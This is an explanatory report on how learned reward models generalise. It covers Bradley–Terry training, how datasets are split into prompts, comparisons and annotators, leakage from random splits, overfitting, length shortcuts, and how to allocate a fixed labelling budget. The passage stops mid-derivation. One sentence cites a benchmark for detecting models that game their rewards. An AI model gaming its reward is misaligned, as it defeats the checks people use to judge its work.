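# Training diversity and generalisation in learned preference models

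## What is a reward model, and to what must it generalise?

A reward model, also called a preference model, is a machine-learning model that scores outputs. Developers train it on human judgements that one output is better than another, so that preferred outputs score higher, and then use it to score outputs that no human has judged. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the technique into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Reward models can also score an image generator's pictures or a robot's movements.

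Developers ask raters for comparisons because people find comparing answers easier than grading them. As Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two answers is better.

In this report, an input is whatever a model responds to, which may be a text prompt, an image prompt, or a scene in which a robot acts. A response is one candidate output for that input. A comparison is a judgement that one response is better than another, and an annotator is whoever makes it, usually a person but sometimes a model. Annotators can judge responses to only a small share of the inputs a reward model will receive in use, so its usefulness depends on how well it ranks responses to the rest.

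### From comparisons to scores

An annotator might compare two answers to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" Answer A suggests blotting the stain and rinsing it in cold water, while answer B suggests hot water and hard scrubbing. The annotator prefers A. Another comparison might involve a robot arm that has to carry a full cup across a table with an open laptop in the middle. One path goes straight over the laptop, and the other goes around it but takes longer. The annotator prefers the longer path. Each comparison adds one record to the training data, containing the input, the two responses and which one the annotator preferred.

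The reward model computes a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to input $x$. To connect scores with choices, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is 0.73. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, averaged over all comparisons.

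| Score gap, A minus B | Probability of preferring A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The loss is much larger when the model misorders a pair by a wide margin than by a narrow one. It also never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the score gaps on pairs the model already orders correctly.

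To build a reward model for language, developers usually take a pretrained language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss for robot manipulation. A small network on top of frozen image and text encoders scores camera views of a scene, given a written goal. The preferences come from a simulator's reward function rather than from people.

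The standard measure of a reward model is accuracy, which Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) define in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* as the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random guessing therefore gives 50% accuracy on average. The size of the gap between scores doesn't matter, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 4. Held-out accuracy is accuracy on comparisons that weren't used in training.

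### What the scores leave open

Add the same number to every score for one input, and the loss stays exactly where it was. Write $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ may be any function of the input alone. Then

$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) + c(x) - r(x,B) - c(x) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to one input leaves every probability and loss term unchanged, because the constant cancels. Scores of 102 and 101 for the two laundry answers fit the annotator's choice as well as scores of 2 and 1. Comparisons between answers to the same input therefore don't show how answers to different inputs rank against each other, and a good laundry answer that scores 2 is not necessarily worse than a mediocre poem that scores 5.

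This doesn't matter for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, but it matters a good deal when someone uses the scores to filter responses to many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect on HelpSteer, a set of responses that annotators rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained copies of one small language model either on the rating differences within each prompt alone, or on those differences plus each prompt's average rating. The version trained without the averages ordered responses within a prompt slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%). But when they used each version to select the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts, the responses selected by the version without the averages had a mean rating 0.118 points lower than those selected by the other. In a companion experiment on preference pairs, ordinary Bradley–Terry training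 did 0.180 points worse than the version that learned the averages.

The free constants do carry some information, though. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also took six released reward models and subtracted each prompt's average score, which leaves every ordering within a prompt intact. The selected responses got worse for all six, including three trained only on pairs. Those three had therefore learned something about which prompts had good answers, even though the loss did not require it, presumably because one pretrained network computes all the scores.

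Annotators could also compare responses to different inputs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this, and argues that pairs drawn from different prompts differ more in quality on average, which can make the labels more reliable. Such comparisons would put scores for different inputs on a common scale, if people can sensibly compare the quality of a laundry tip with that of a poem. But nearly all preference data come from comparisons within one input, which fix only the difference between two scores on that input. Anything the model gets right about an ink stain must therefore carry over from features that the two prompts share.

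### Three numbers behind a dataset

Papers tend to report the size of a preference dataset as a count of comparisons. That count hides three quantities: the number of distinct inputs, the number of comparisons per input, and the number of annotators. Rankings make the difference large, because an annotator who ranks $K$ responses to one prompt produces $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons at a stroke, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Here are two invented datasets with 3,600 comparisons each:

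| | Dataset P | Dataset Q |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 3,600 | 100 |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | 9 |
| Comparisons per prompt | 1 | 36 |
| Annotators | 60 | 2 |
| Comparisons per annotator | 60 | 1,800 |

Training on Q gives a model examples of many levels of quality on very few subjects, all judged by the same two people. Training on P gives it one comparison on each of thousands of subjects, but little information about any single annotator.

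Real datasets vary just as widely. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) give counts for two collections of conversations between people and chatbots in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. PRISM has about 1,400 users, 27,200 conversational turns and 57,900 preference pairs, or roughly two pairs per turn and 41 per user. The English part of the COMMUNITY dataset that they used has about 770 users, 45,800 turns and 137,000 pairs, or three per turn and 178 per user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a filtered set of judgements on summaries of Reddit posts that has only 40 annotators, each with about 3,750 pairs.

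Counting inputs also takes judgement, because successive turns of one conversation share their history. PRISM's 27,200 turns come from only 8,000 conversations, so they surely cover fewer than 27,200 separate subjects.

### Four tests

"Does it generalise?" can mean at least four things. In rough order of difficulty, a reward model may have to order:

1. New comparisons on training inputs: a third answer to the red-wine question, or a third path around the same laptop.
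2. New inputs of the same kind: a question about ink on a sofa, or a table with the objects in other places.
3. Inputs of another kind: a request to fix a bug in a program, or a scene in which the robot has to close a drawer.
4. The choices of new annotators: someone who likes short answers, or someone who would rather have the cup sooner and risk the laptop.

No sharp line separates new inputs of the same kind from inputs of a different kind. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a reward model whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.29% when researchers translated the prompts into other languages, a mild change that keeps the subject matter the same. Benchmarks often test models on new inputs, and about 70% of *RewardBench 2* (2025) consists of previously unreleased human-written prompts. Krack and colleagues trained on 24 robot tasks and held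 out drawer-closing as a more distant kind of input.

A reward model that does better than another on one test does not always do better on a different test. Razin and colleagues compared reward models that have a separate scoring layer with ones that compute the score from the language model's own probabilities, training both on the same general chat data. The type with the scoring layer tended to do better on ordinary test data and on paraphrased or translated responses, but the other type did as well or better on mathematics and code.

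Generalising to new annotators is separate from generalising to new inputs, since a new annotator can judge either familiar inputs or new ones. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) has separate data splits for familiar users on new prompts, new users on familiar prompts, and new users on new prompts. *LoRe* (2025) also reports accuracy separately for users seen in training and new users.

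### Why a random split flatters the model

The easiest way to hold out data is to shuffle all the comparisons and set a tenth of them aside. This tests a reward model on new inputs only if each input has a single comparison. When inputs have many comparisons, almost every held-out comparison shares its input with others in the training set, so the test measures only how well the model judges new comparisons on training inputs. In dataset Q, for example, each input has 36 comparisons, and the chance that all of them are held out is practically zero.

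A random split can give a high score to a reward model that has learned nothing general about quality. Suppose the model is a lookup table that stores a score for each response it has seen, and that it is trained on dataset Q with one comparison withheld at random from each ranking of nine. If the withheld pair, A and B, were not neighbours in the ranking (28 cases in 36), the table can still order them, because it has seen A beat some response C and C beat B. If they were neighbours, it scores them equally. Counting a tie as half correct, its expected held-out accuracy is 32/36, or 89%, but on any new prompt it scores 50%. This is overfitting, a fit to the training comparisons that does not carry over to new prompts, and the random split fails to detect it. Real reward models generalise better than the lookup table but less well than the ideal. *Training language models to follow instructions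 with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that its reward model overfit within a single pass over shuffled comparisons.

In Kirin (2026), *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, a simple classifier on a frozen language model's internal states seemed to predict with 84.5% accuracy which of two replies a person preferred. But the data held two mirror-image rows for every comparison, and a random split by row had put matching rows in both the training and test sets. Splitting by comparison and fixing a separate fault in the handling of long texts reduced the accuracy to 61.5%. This shows that an inflated accuracy can look plausible. The 23-point drop does not estimate how much a random split would inflate the accuracy of a full reward model, because this leak was cruder than a shared prompt and the classifier was tiny.

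The remedy is to keep comparisons that share a unit, such as a prompt, in the same split. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) makes this a fixed rule for its datasets. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting models that game their rewards, groups by prompt because several of its sources use the same prompt for both good and bad responses.

When a dataset is split by user, the test set may or may not have new annotators, because the users are not always the people who judge the replies. Ouyang and colleagues split by the customers who wrote the prompts, but hired labellers did the judging, so the test set had new inputs and may have had familiar annotators. In PRISM, the people who wrote the prompts also judged the replies. When Verhoeven and colleagues split PRISM by user, the inputs and annotators changed together, so a drop in accuracy could come from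 either.

### How high can accuracy go?

People's preferences differ, which limits how accurately any model can predict a choice without knowing who is choosing. In the InstructGPT project, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points), and held-out labellers agreed with each other on 77.3%.

The ceiling on a model's accuracy can be higher than the 72.6% agreement rate between labellers. Suppose that on every comparison each labeller independently picks the majority's favourite with probability $q$. Two labellers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, while a model that always names the favourite is right with probability $q$. Agreement of 72.6% gives $q \approx 0.84$, so the ceiling is about 84%. At the other extreme, labellers might be unanimous on 45% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest, which gives the same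 agreement rate but a ceiling of only 72.6%. The actual ceiling is somewhere between these two values, and we can't tell where from the agreement rate alone. For the held-out group, the same calculations give a range from 77% to 87%.

An accuracy in the low seventies on this sort of data may therefore be close to the best possible, or ten points short of it. Accuracies from different fields are also hard to compare. The simulator in Krack and colleagues' robot experiments gives consistent preference labels, so 80% there leaves far more room for improvement than 80% on human judgements of chatbot answers.

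A model that is given the labeller's identity might get past the ceiling, depending on why labellers disagree. It could predict disagreements that arise because one labeller consistently prefers caution and another brevity, but not those that arise because each labeller's judgements vary from day to day. Measuring agreement between labellers does not distinguish these causes, but asking the same labeller to judge the same pair twice would.

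## Why does a reward model overfit when it sees few inputs?

Training on dataset Q, which has 100 prompts with 36 comparisons each, can go wrong in three ways. The same few responses recur throughout training, so the network can memorise them instead of learning what makes a text good. Much of what the model will later have to score appears in at most one training comparison, so those scores depend on chance. And with so few prompts, features unrelated to quality can happen to correlate with the annotators' choices. These problems often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others, and one of the remedies can make another problem worse.

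### Reusing the same responses

The best-known evidence on reusing responses is that InstructGPT's reward model overfit in a single pass over shuffled comparison pairs. Labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, with each response appearing in three to eight of them. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the reward model tends to overfit after one pass anyway, and when the pairs are shuffled together, it sees each response up to eight times in that pass.

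Repetition matters more because the eight comparisons that share an answer can also share an error. Suppose a labeller misreads the best of nine answers and ranks it last. All eight pairs that contain this answer are now wrong. Eight labellers who each judged one pair would be very unlikely to all make this mistake. In a shuffled pool, the mistake appears in eight separate updates, and the network can easily fit them all by giving that particular text a low score. Comparisons that share an input therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons, by an amount calculated in the next section.

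Ouyang and colleagues cured the overfitting by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. The network scores each of the $K$ responses once, and the loss for the prompt is the average over its pairs:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of $z$. If all the scores start out equal, this loss moves each score up or down in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. In a ranking of nine, the top response has eight wins, the bottom one has eight losses, and the middle one has four of each, so its score does not change. One update therefore puts the whole ranking in order. In a shuffled pool, the top response instead gets eight separate updates, most of them after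 the network has already adjusted to that text. Grouping also takes less compute, because the network scores nine responses instead of both responses in each of 36 pairs.

The InstructGPT paper describes the gain in validation accuracy and loss as large but gives no figures. Besides ending the repetition, grouping changed how much each prompt counts, which may account for some of the improvement. In a shuffled pool, a prompt with nine responses counts six times as much as a prompt with four, whereas after grouping the two count equally. Grouping adds no information, so the misread answer is still ranked last.

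Recent practice limits repetition both within a pass through the data and across passes. Lambert's textbook gives one pass, or epoch, as the most common choice. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, trained Chinese reward models on prompts with about five responses each. They kept a prompt's responses in one batch when they fit, moved the rest to later batches, and never put the same response in two batches. Some pairs are lost because responses in different batches are never compared, but this limits overfitting and saves computation. They trained for two epochs on their human-labelled data because that gave the best results.

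How harmful extra epochs look depends partly on whether we measure loss or accuracy. A reward model that orders 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with every score gap equal to 1, has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 1.31 = 0.61. If more training widens every gap to 4 without changing any order, the loss doubles to 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 4.02 = 1.22, which is worse than guessing, while the accuracy stays at 70%. This would look like severe overfitting to someone tracking only the loss. In the InstructGPT case, grouping improved both loss and accuracy, so overly wide gaps were not the whole problem there.

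Training for several epochs doesn't always lead to memorisation. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for several epochs on three datasets of between 19,600 and 100,000 pairs, and tracked the gap between the two responses' scores in every training pair. From the second epoch on, most gaps stayed near zero and changed little, whereas they would have widened if the models had been memorising the pairs.

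### One comparison where there should be many

Scarce comparisons cause a different problem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) isolate it in *Iterative Data Smoothing* using a three-armed bandit, a standard toy problem with three options, in an example small enough to work out by hand. The options can stand for three responses, A, B and C, whose scores are stored in a table rather than computed from text by a network.

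In a simple example, response A has a true score of 1 and responses B and C each have a true score of 0, so under the Bradley–Terry model an annotator prefers A to either of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. A beats B about 731 times, which gives a fitted gap of $\ln(731/269)$, or 1.00, with a standard error of about 0.07. With only one label for A and C, the loss keeps falling as the gap in favour of the chosen response grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap. The annotator picks C with probability 0.27, and the fitted model then puts C infinitely far above A, so anyone who uses it to choose the best response gets C.

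More comparisons between A and B don't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the fitted model's loss on new comparisons exceeds the ideal by an arbitrarily large amount with probability at least 0.09. If A and C are compared once per dataset on average, they are compared exactly once with probability 0.37. C then ends up above A with probability 0.27, which gives 0.37 × 0.27, or about 0.10, close to the proven bound. The risk grows with the number of rare responses. If ten responses as bad as C are each compared with A once, at least one ends up above A with probability $1 - 0.73^{10}$, or 96%.

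A language model scores new responses by the features they share with responses it was trained on, but some of those features may be rare in the training data. If only one training comparison involves bleach, a single person's choice may determine how the model scores advice about bleach, and another thousand comparisons of poems won't correct it. A dataset with many comparisons on few inputs can therefore still contain almost no data about anything outside those inputs.

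The same example shows why stopping early helps. Zhu and colleagues show that one gradient step from equal scores moves each score in proportion to wins minus losses. If A beat B 731 times out of 1,000 and C won its only comparison with A, the net counts are 461 for A, 1 for C and −462 for B. A ranks first despite the wrong label because C's one win can't outweigh A's hundreds. The scores are still crude, since they put C far above B when the two are equally good.

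To do better than stopping early, Zhu and colleagues soften the labels during training. Each comparison starts with a label $y = 1$ for the response that won. Then they repeat three steps:

1. Update the scores by gradient descent, using the current labels.
2. Compute the probability $p$ that the updated model gives to the response that won.
3. Replace the label with a mixture of the old label and that probability, $y_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,p$, where $\beta$ sets how fast labels change.

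The method works because scores and labels move at different speeds. The loss is an average over all comparisons, so 1,000 comparisons of A and B move their score gap about a thousand times faster than one comparison moves the gap between A and C. The labels all move at the same speed. The gap between A and B settles near its correct value while the labels are still close to where they started. But the scores for A and C have hardly moved by then, so the model still predicts about 0.5 and the label drifts from 1 towards 0.5. Once the label reaches the prediction, the comparison stops changing the scores. The model's prediction for A and C therefore stays close to 0.5, which is about right after a single comparison.

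However, Zhu and colleagues also prove that the process has only one resting point, where the gap is zero and the label is one half, for well-measured and rare pairs alike. If it runs long enough, training erases everything the model had learned. Their guarantee covers the period after the scores of common pairs have settled and before their labels have drifted far.

Zhu and colleagues then tried the method on real reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The comparisons came from a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, relabelled using the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model that was treated as the ground truth. Under ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs, but with softened labels the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. The theory doesn't really cover this result, because the proof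 assumes that the labels change much more slowly than they did in the experiments. With $\beta$ set to 0.7, if the model is still undecided about a pair, the label drops from 1 to 0.65 after one epoch and to 0.55 after two. They also went back to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which may partly explain why the test loss fell so steadily.

A simpler precaution is to penalise large scores. Wen and colleagues added the average squared score to the loss, with a weight of 0.1. For a single comparison between two responses whose scores are otherwise free, this penalty limits the gap between the scores to about 2.1, a predicted probability of 0.89. Without it, the gap would grow without limit. The penalty makes the error smaller when the label was a fluke, but the gap still has the wrong sign.

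### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the preferred response on the training inputs but isn't what the annotator cares about. In the robot arm example, the arm carries a cup of water and a laptop stands left of centre. Paths that swing right avoid the laptop, so "swing right" predicts the annotator's choice in every comparison from that scene. The rule would still hold for a thousand more paths around the same laptop, but one new scene with the laptop on the right would show that it is wrong.

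In a toy model with invented numbers, there are 1,000 irrelevant features. Within each scene, a feature either agrees with the true preference on every comparison or reverses it on every comparison, with equal probability and independently of the other features and scenes. The probability that a given feature agrees in all of $n$ scenes is then $2^{-n}$.

| Scenes in the training data | Shortcuts left out of 1,000 | Shortcuts left out of 1,000,000 |
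|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 1 | 977 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

With five scenes, about 31 shortcut features fit the data as well as the true preference does, so the comparisons can't identify the true one. More comparisons within those scenes remove none of these shortcuts, but each new scene removes half of those that remain. A thousand times as many possible shortcuts would therefore require only ten more scenes.

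The toy model overstates the problem in one way and understates it in two. It overstates it because real features rarely agree perfectly with the annotator within a scene, so further comparisons on the same input do expose some of them. It understates it, first, because scenes from one laboratory share a table, a camera and a light source, and so may amount to fewer independent scenes. Second, and most important, many shortcuts don't reverse at even odds. A feature that agrees with the annotator in 90% of scenes has a 0.12 probability of agreeing in all of 20 scenes, and even after it fails once or twice, a network may keep using it because it still lowers the average loss.

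Length is one of these persistent shortcuts. Singhal and colleagues studied it in three datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgements of long answers to questions; Stack, where votes on a technical forum decide which answer is better; and RLCD, a set of conversations with automatically generated preferences. For each dataset, they measured a reward model's accuracy and how strongly its scores correlated with length among eight responses to the same prompt.

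| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary reward model: accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Ordinary reward model: correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| After balancing lengths: accuracy | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| After balancing lengths: correlation | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| After adding random pairs: accuracy | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
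| After adding random pairs: correlation | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Response length predicts annotators' choices only slightly better than chance, yet the models' scores follow it closely. In most of the training pairs that the models scored far apart, annotators had preferred the longer response, and most of the models' confident mistakes came from favouring the longer response. Training on thousands of prompts didn't stop the models from relying on length, because longer responses tend to win throughout the data.

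Balancing means dropping pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often. It removed the correlation between reward and length in two of three datasets but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points in all three. Some of that loss is expected if longer responses also tend to win in the test data. Random pairing reduced the correlation without lowering accuracy. Singhal and colleagues labelled a response that had lost on its own prompt as better than a response that had won on a different prompt. A model can fit such a pair only by learning which response matches the prompt.

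### When more comparisons made a reward model worse

An experiment in a video game closely resembles the toy model. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained an agent to play part of the console game *Bleeding Edge*. The agent starts at one of four places on an island and can leave by one of three jump pads. A program generated the preferences by ranking runs that reached the desired pad first, runs that reached another pad second, and runs that reached none last. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher. The agent made 2,400 runs, with 1,000 in the pool for training reward models and 1,400 in the test set.

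The experiment compared two kinds of reward model. The first scored each run from the internal states of the agent, which had already learned to imitate many hours of human play. The second scored it from a random projection of the raw images. When the left pad was the desired one, both models tended to improve with more comparisons. When the right pad was the desired one, the first model reached about 90% accuracy with 100 comparisons and 100% with half a million, while the second got worse with more comparisons and ended at about 20%.

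Jelley and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfit by learning a shortcut. Of the runs that reached the right pad, 84% began at the same place in the bottom left, so the model may have learned to prefer short runs from there. Adding more comparisons couldn't correct this, because they paired more runs from the same four starting places.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The training and test runs came from the same agent and the same starting places, so a shortcut that worked on one set should have worked about as well on the other. Instead, the reward model ordered four in five test pairs the wrong way round, which is much worse than guessing. Jelley and colleagues call the trend surprising and offer the shortcut only as a possible explanation. They could have checked it directly by rearranging the starting places in the test runs.

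The model that succeeded also shows that reusing inputs heavily doesn't always cause overfitting. Comparing 1,000 runs gives 499,500 pairs, and each run appears in 999 of them. Jelley and colleagues trained on these pairs for 50 epochs, and the model built on the agent still ordered every test pair correctly. But its labels contained no mistakes, the agent's network stayed frozen while a small network on top of it learned the scores, and training penalised large values. Reuse probably does most harm when the labels contain errors and the trainable network is large enough to memorise them.

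### Scoring the response and neglecting the prompt

A language reward model can also score responses while largely ignoring the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a released 8-billion-parameter reward model on response pairs from two of its own training sets. They replaced each pair's prompt with other prompts from the same dataset and recomputed the gap between the two responses' scores. The gaps stayed centred near their original values.

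The usual loss doesn't prevent a reward model from ignoring the prompt. A given pair of responses generally appears under only one prompt, so the model can fit the labels from the responses alone. This is more likely when there are few prompts, and a model trained on a single prompt can't learn how prompts matter. But the model that Mao and colleagues tested had plenty of prompts, so the problem isn't limited to small datasets.

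Some insensitivity to the prompt is reasonable. A garbled answer is bad whatever the question was, and when neither response fits a substituted prompt, general quality is about all that is left to compare. The errors come where a change of prompt ought to reverse the order. To separate the two, Mao and colleagues split the score gap $\Delta r(x)$ between two responses into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is the rest. The prompt-free gap is the number $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ that solves

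$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta_{\text{free}})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where the average runs over prompts, weighted by how likely each one is to have led to these two responses. After this amount has been subtracted, the model favours neither response on average, so any preference that remains depends on the prompt.

As an invented example, suppose a model compares the two laundry answers, cold water and blotting against hot water and scrubbing, on three equally weighted prompts. Its gap in favour of cold water is 3 for the wine stain, 2 for ink on a sofa and −1 for a greasy baking tray. The prompt-free gap is about 1.5, which leaves a prompt-related gap of about 1.5 for the wine, 0.5 for the ink and −2.5 for the tray. If the model ignored the prompt and had a gap of 3 in all three cases, its prompt-free gap would be 3, its prompt-related gap would be zero, and it would recommend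 cold water even for the baking tray.

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which pairs to train on. At each step they update the model on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap and put the others back for later. They tested this in three settings, using RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models:

- In a dataset built so that the longer response won 80% of the time, the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.
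- In another, they copied half of the original pairs, reversed the preference in each copy, and added an instruction to the prompt that justified the reversal, such as a request for the shortest possible answer. Ordinary training reached 46.4%, against 52.0% for training on the original data alone. Their method recovered almost all of the difference, with 51.6%.
- On 300,000 ordinary pairs, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 72% to 82%. A rival method that adds artificial pairs reached 77%.

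In the second result, ordinary training still relied mostly on the responses, even though the same two responses appeared under different prompts with opposite labels. The gain on ordinary data is harder to interpret. The model often still gets pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap wrong, so some of the improvement may just come from more training on hard examples.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

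| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping all pairs from one prompt | Reuse within an epoch | Thin data and shortcuts |
| Stopping after one or two epochs | Reuse across epochs, and runaway gaps | Shortcuts that the model learns early |
| Penalty on large scores | Runaway gaps | Gaps with the wrong sign |
| Softened labels | Thin data | Shortcuts, which they may strengthen |
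| Balancing the data | One known shortcut | Every shortcut nobody thought of |
| Random pairing, or holding back pairs with large prompt-free gaps | Neglect of the prompt | Shortcuts that involve the prompt |
| A scoring network built on a pretrained model | Shortcuts that are easier to learn than the real preference | Biases that run through the whole dataset |

Softened labels can strengthen a shortcut because they pull each label towards what the model already predicts. Suppose a model favours long answers and gives a probability of only 0.1 to a short answer the annotator preferred. With $\beta$ at 0.7, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. The comparison now counts in favour of the longer answer, although it was one of the few that could have corrected the model. This follows from the formula, but how often it happens in practice would depend on how early the model learns the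 shortcut.

Other methods try to filter shortcuts out of the model's internal representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that compresses each response and keeps only what helps to predict preferences. This can remove noise, but not a feature that predicts the training preferences perfectly. In the toy model with five scenes, the 31 surviving shortcuts are as informative as the true preference, so nothing in this kind of filter's objective favours removing them. The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* instead reduces the information that the scores contain about particular attributes, such as length. It can therefore remove a shortcut that predicts well, but only if someone has specified that shortcut beforehand.

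New inputs are the only remedy that helps with all three problems. They add comparisons where there were none, break accidental shortcuts that nobody has noticed, and, if the total number of comparisons stays fixed, reduce how often each response is repeated. However, they don't break a shortcut that holds throughout the source they come from. For example, ten thousand more questions from a forum where long answers win votes would mostly reinforce the model's preference for long answers.

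## How should a fixed budget be split in theory?

A new input usually costs more than another comparison on an old one. Someone has to find or write the prompt, or rearrange the table in front of a robot, and the annotator has to understand the new input before judging it. So although new inputs help, a developer has to decide how many comparisons to collect on each one. Survey statisticians solved a version of this problem for household interviews, and much of their solution carries over to preference data.

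### The effective number of comparisons

Comparisons in a preference dataset are grouped by input, much as households in many surveys are grouped by village. These surveys first choose a sample of villages and then interview several households in each. Neighbours tend to have similar incomes and diets, so a tenth interview in one village adds less information than a first interview in another.

Suppose every comparison gives a noisy measurement of a quantity $\mu$ that is the same for all inputs, such as how strongly annotators favour short answers. Comparison $j$ on input $i$ then measures

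$$z_{ij} = \mu + u_i + e_{ij}$$

where $u_i$ is peculiar to the input and shifts every comparison on it equally, and $e_{ij}$ is peculiar to the single comparison. If these two terms have variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the within-input correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, interpret $\rho$ as the share of variance that lies between clusters. Comparisons on the same input are independent when $\rho = 0$ and identical when $\rho = 1$, in which case a second comparison adds no information.

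Now average the measurements over $n$ inputs with $m$ comparisons each. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the total variance of one comparison, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm} = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

If all $nm$ comparisons were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/nm$, so the bracket shows how much precision the clustering costs. Dividing the number of comparisons by it gives the effective number of comparisons:

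$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, use the same expression for trials that randomise whole schools or villages. As $m$ grows, the effective number approaches $n/\rho$ but never exceeds it. Here are three ways to spend 3,000 comparisons when $\rho = 0.3$:

| Inputs | Comparisons per input | Effective number | Ceiling for this many inputs |
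|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 10 | 811 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

With 30 inputs, another 3,000 comparisons would raise the effective number from about 98 to about 99.

The value 0.3 is only an illustration. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong report in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey* that $\rho$ in household surveys is often below 0.01 for demographic variables but can reach 0.2 or 0.3 for socio-economic ones. If $\rho$ were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the 30 inputs in the last row would give an effective number of about 1,500.

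Because of the ceiling, more judgements can't always make up for too few prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) estimates how many judgements it takes to show that people prefer one language model to another. If people choose the better model 56% of the time, a study needs about 731 independent judgements for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With $\rho = 0.3$, it needs at least 220 prompts. At 10 judgements per prompt, it needs 271 prompts and 2,710 judgements. With only 200 prompts, no number of judgements is enough. Copas and Hooper derive the same kind of minimum for the number of clusters in a trial.

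### Adding costs

The table above treats all comparisons as equally expensive, in which case one comparison per input is always best. Suppose instead that each input costs $a$ and each comparison costs $b$, so that the whole dataset costs $n(a + mb)$. Multiplying this by the variance of the average removes $n$ and leaves

$$\sigma^2\,\big(1 - \rho + m\rho\big)\left(b + \frac{a}{m}\right)$$

The lower this product, the more precision the budget buys. When multiplied out, only two of its terms depend on $m$: $\rho b m$, which grows with $m$, and $(1-\rho)a/m$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

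$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

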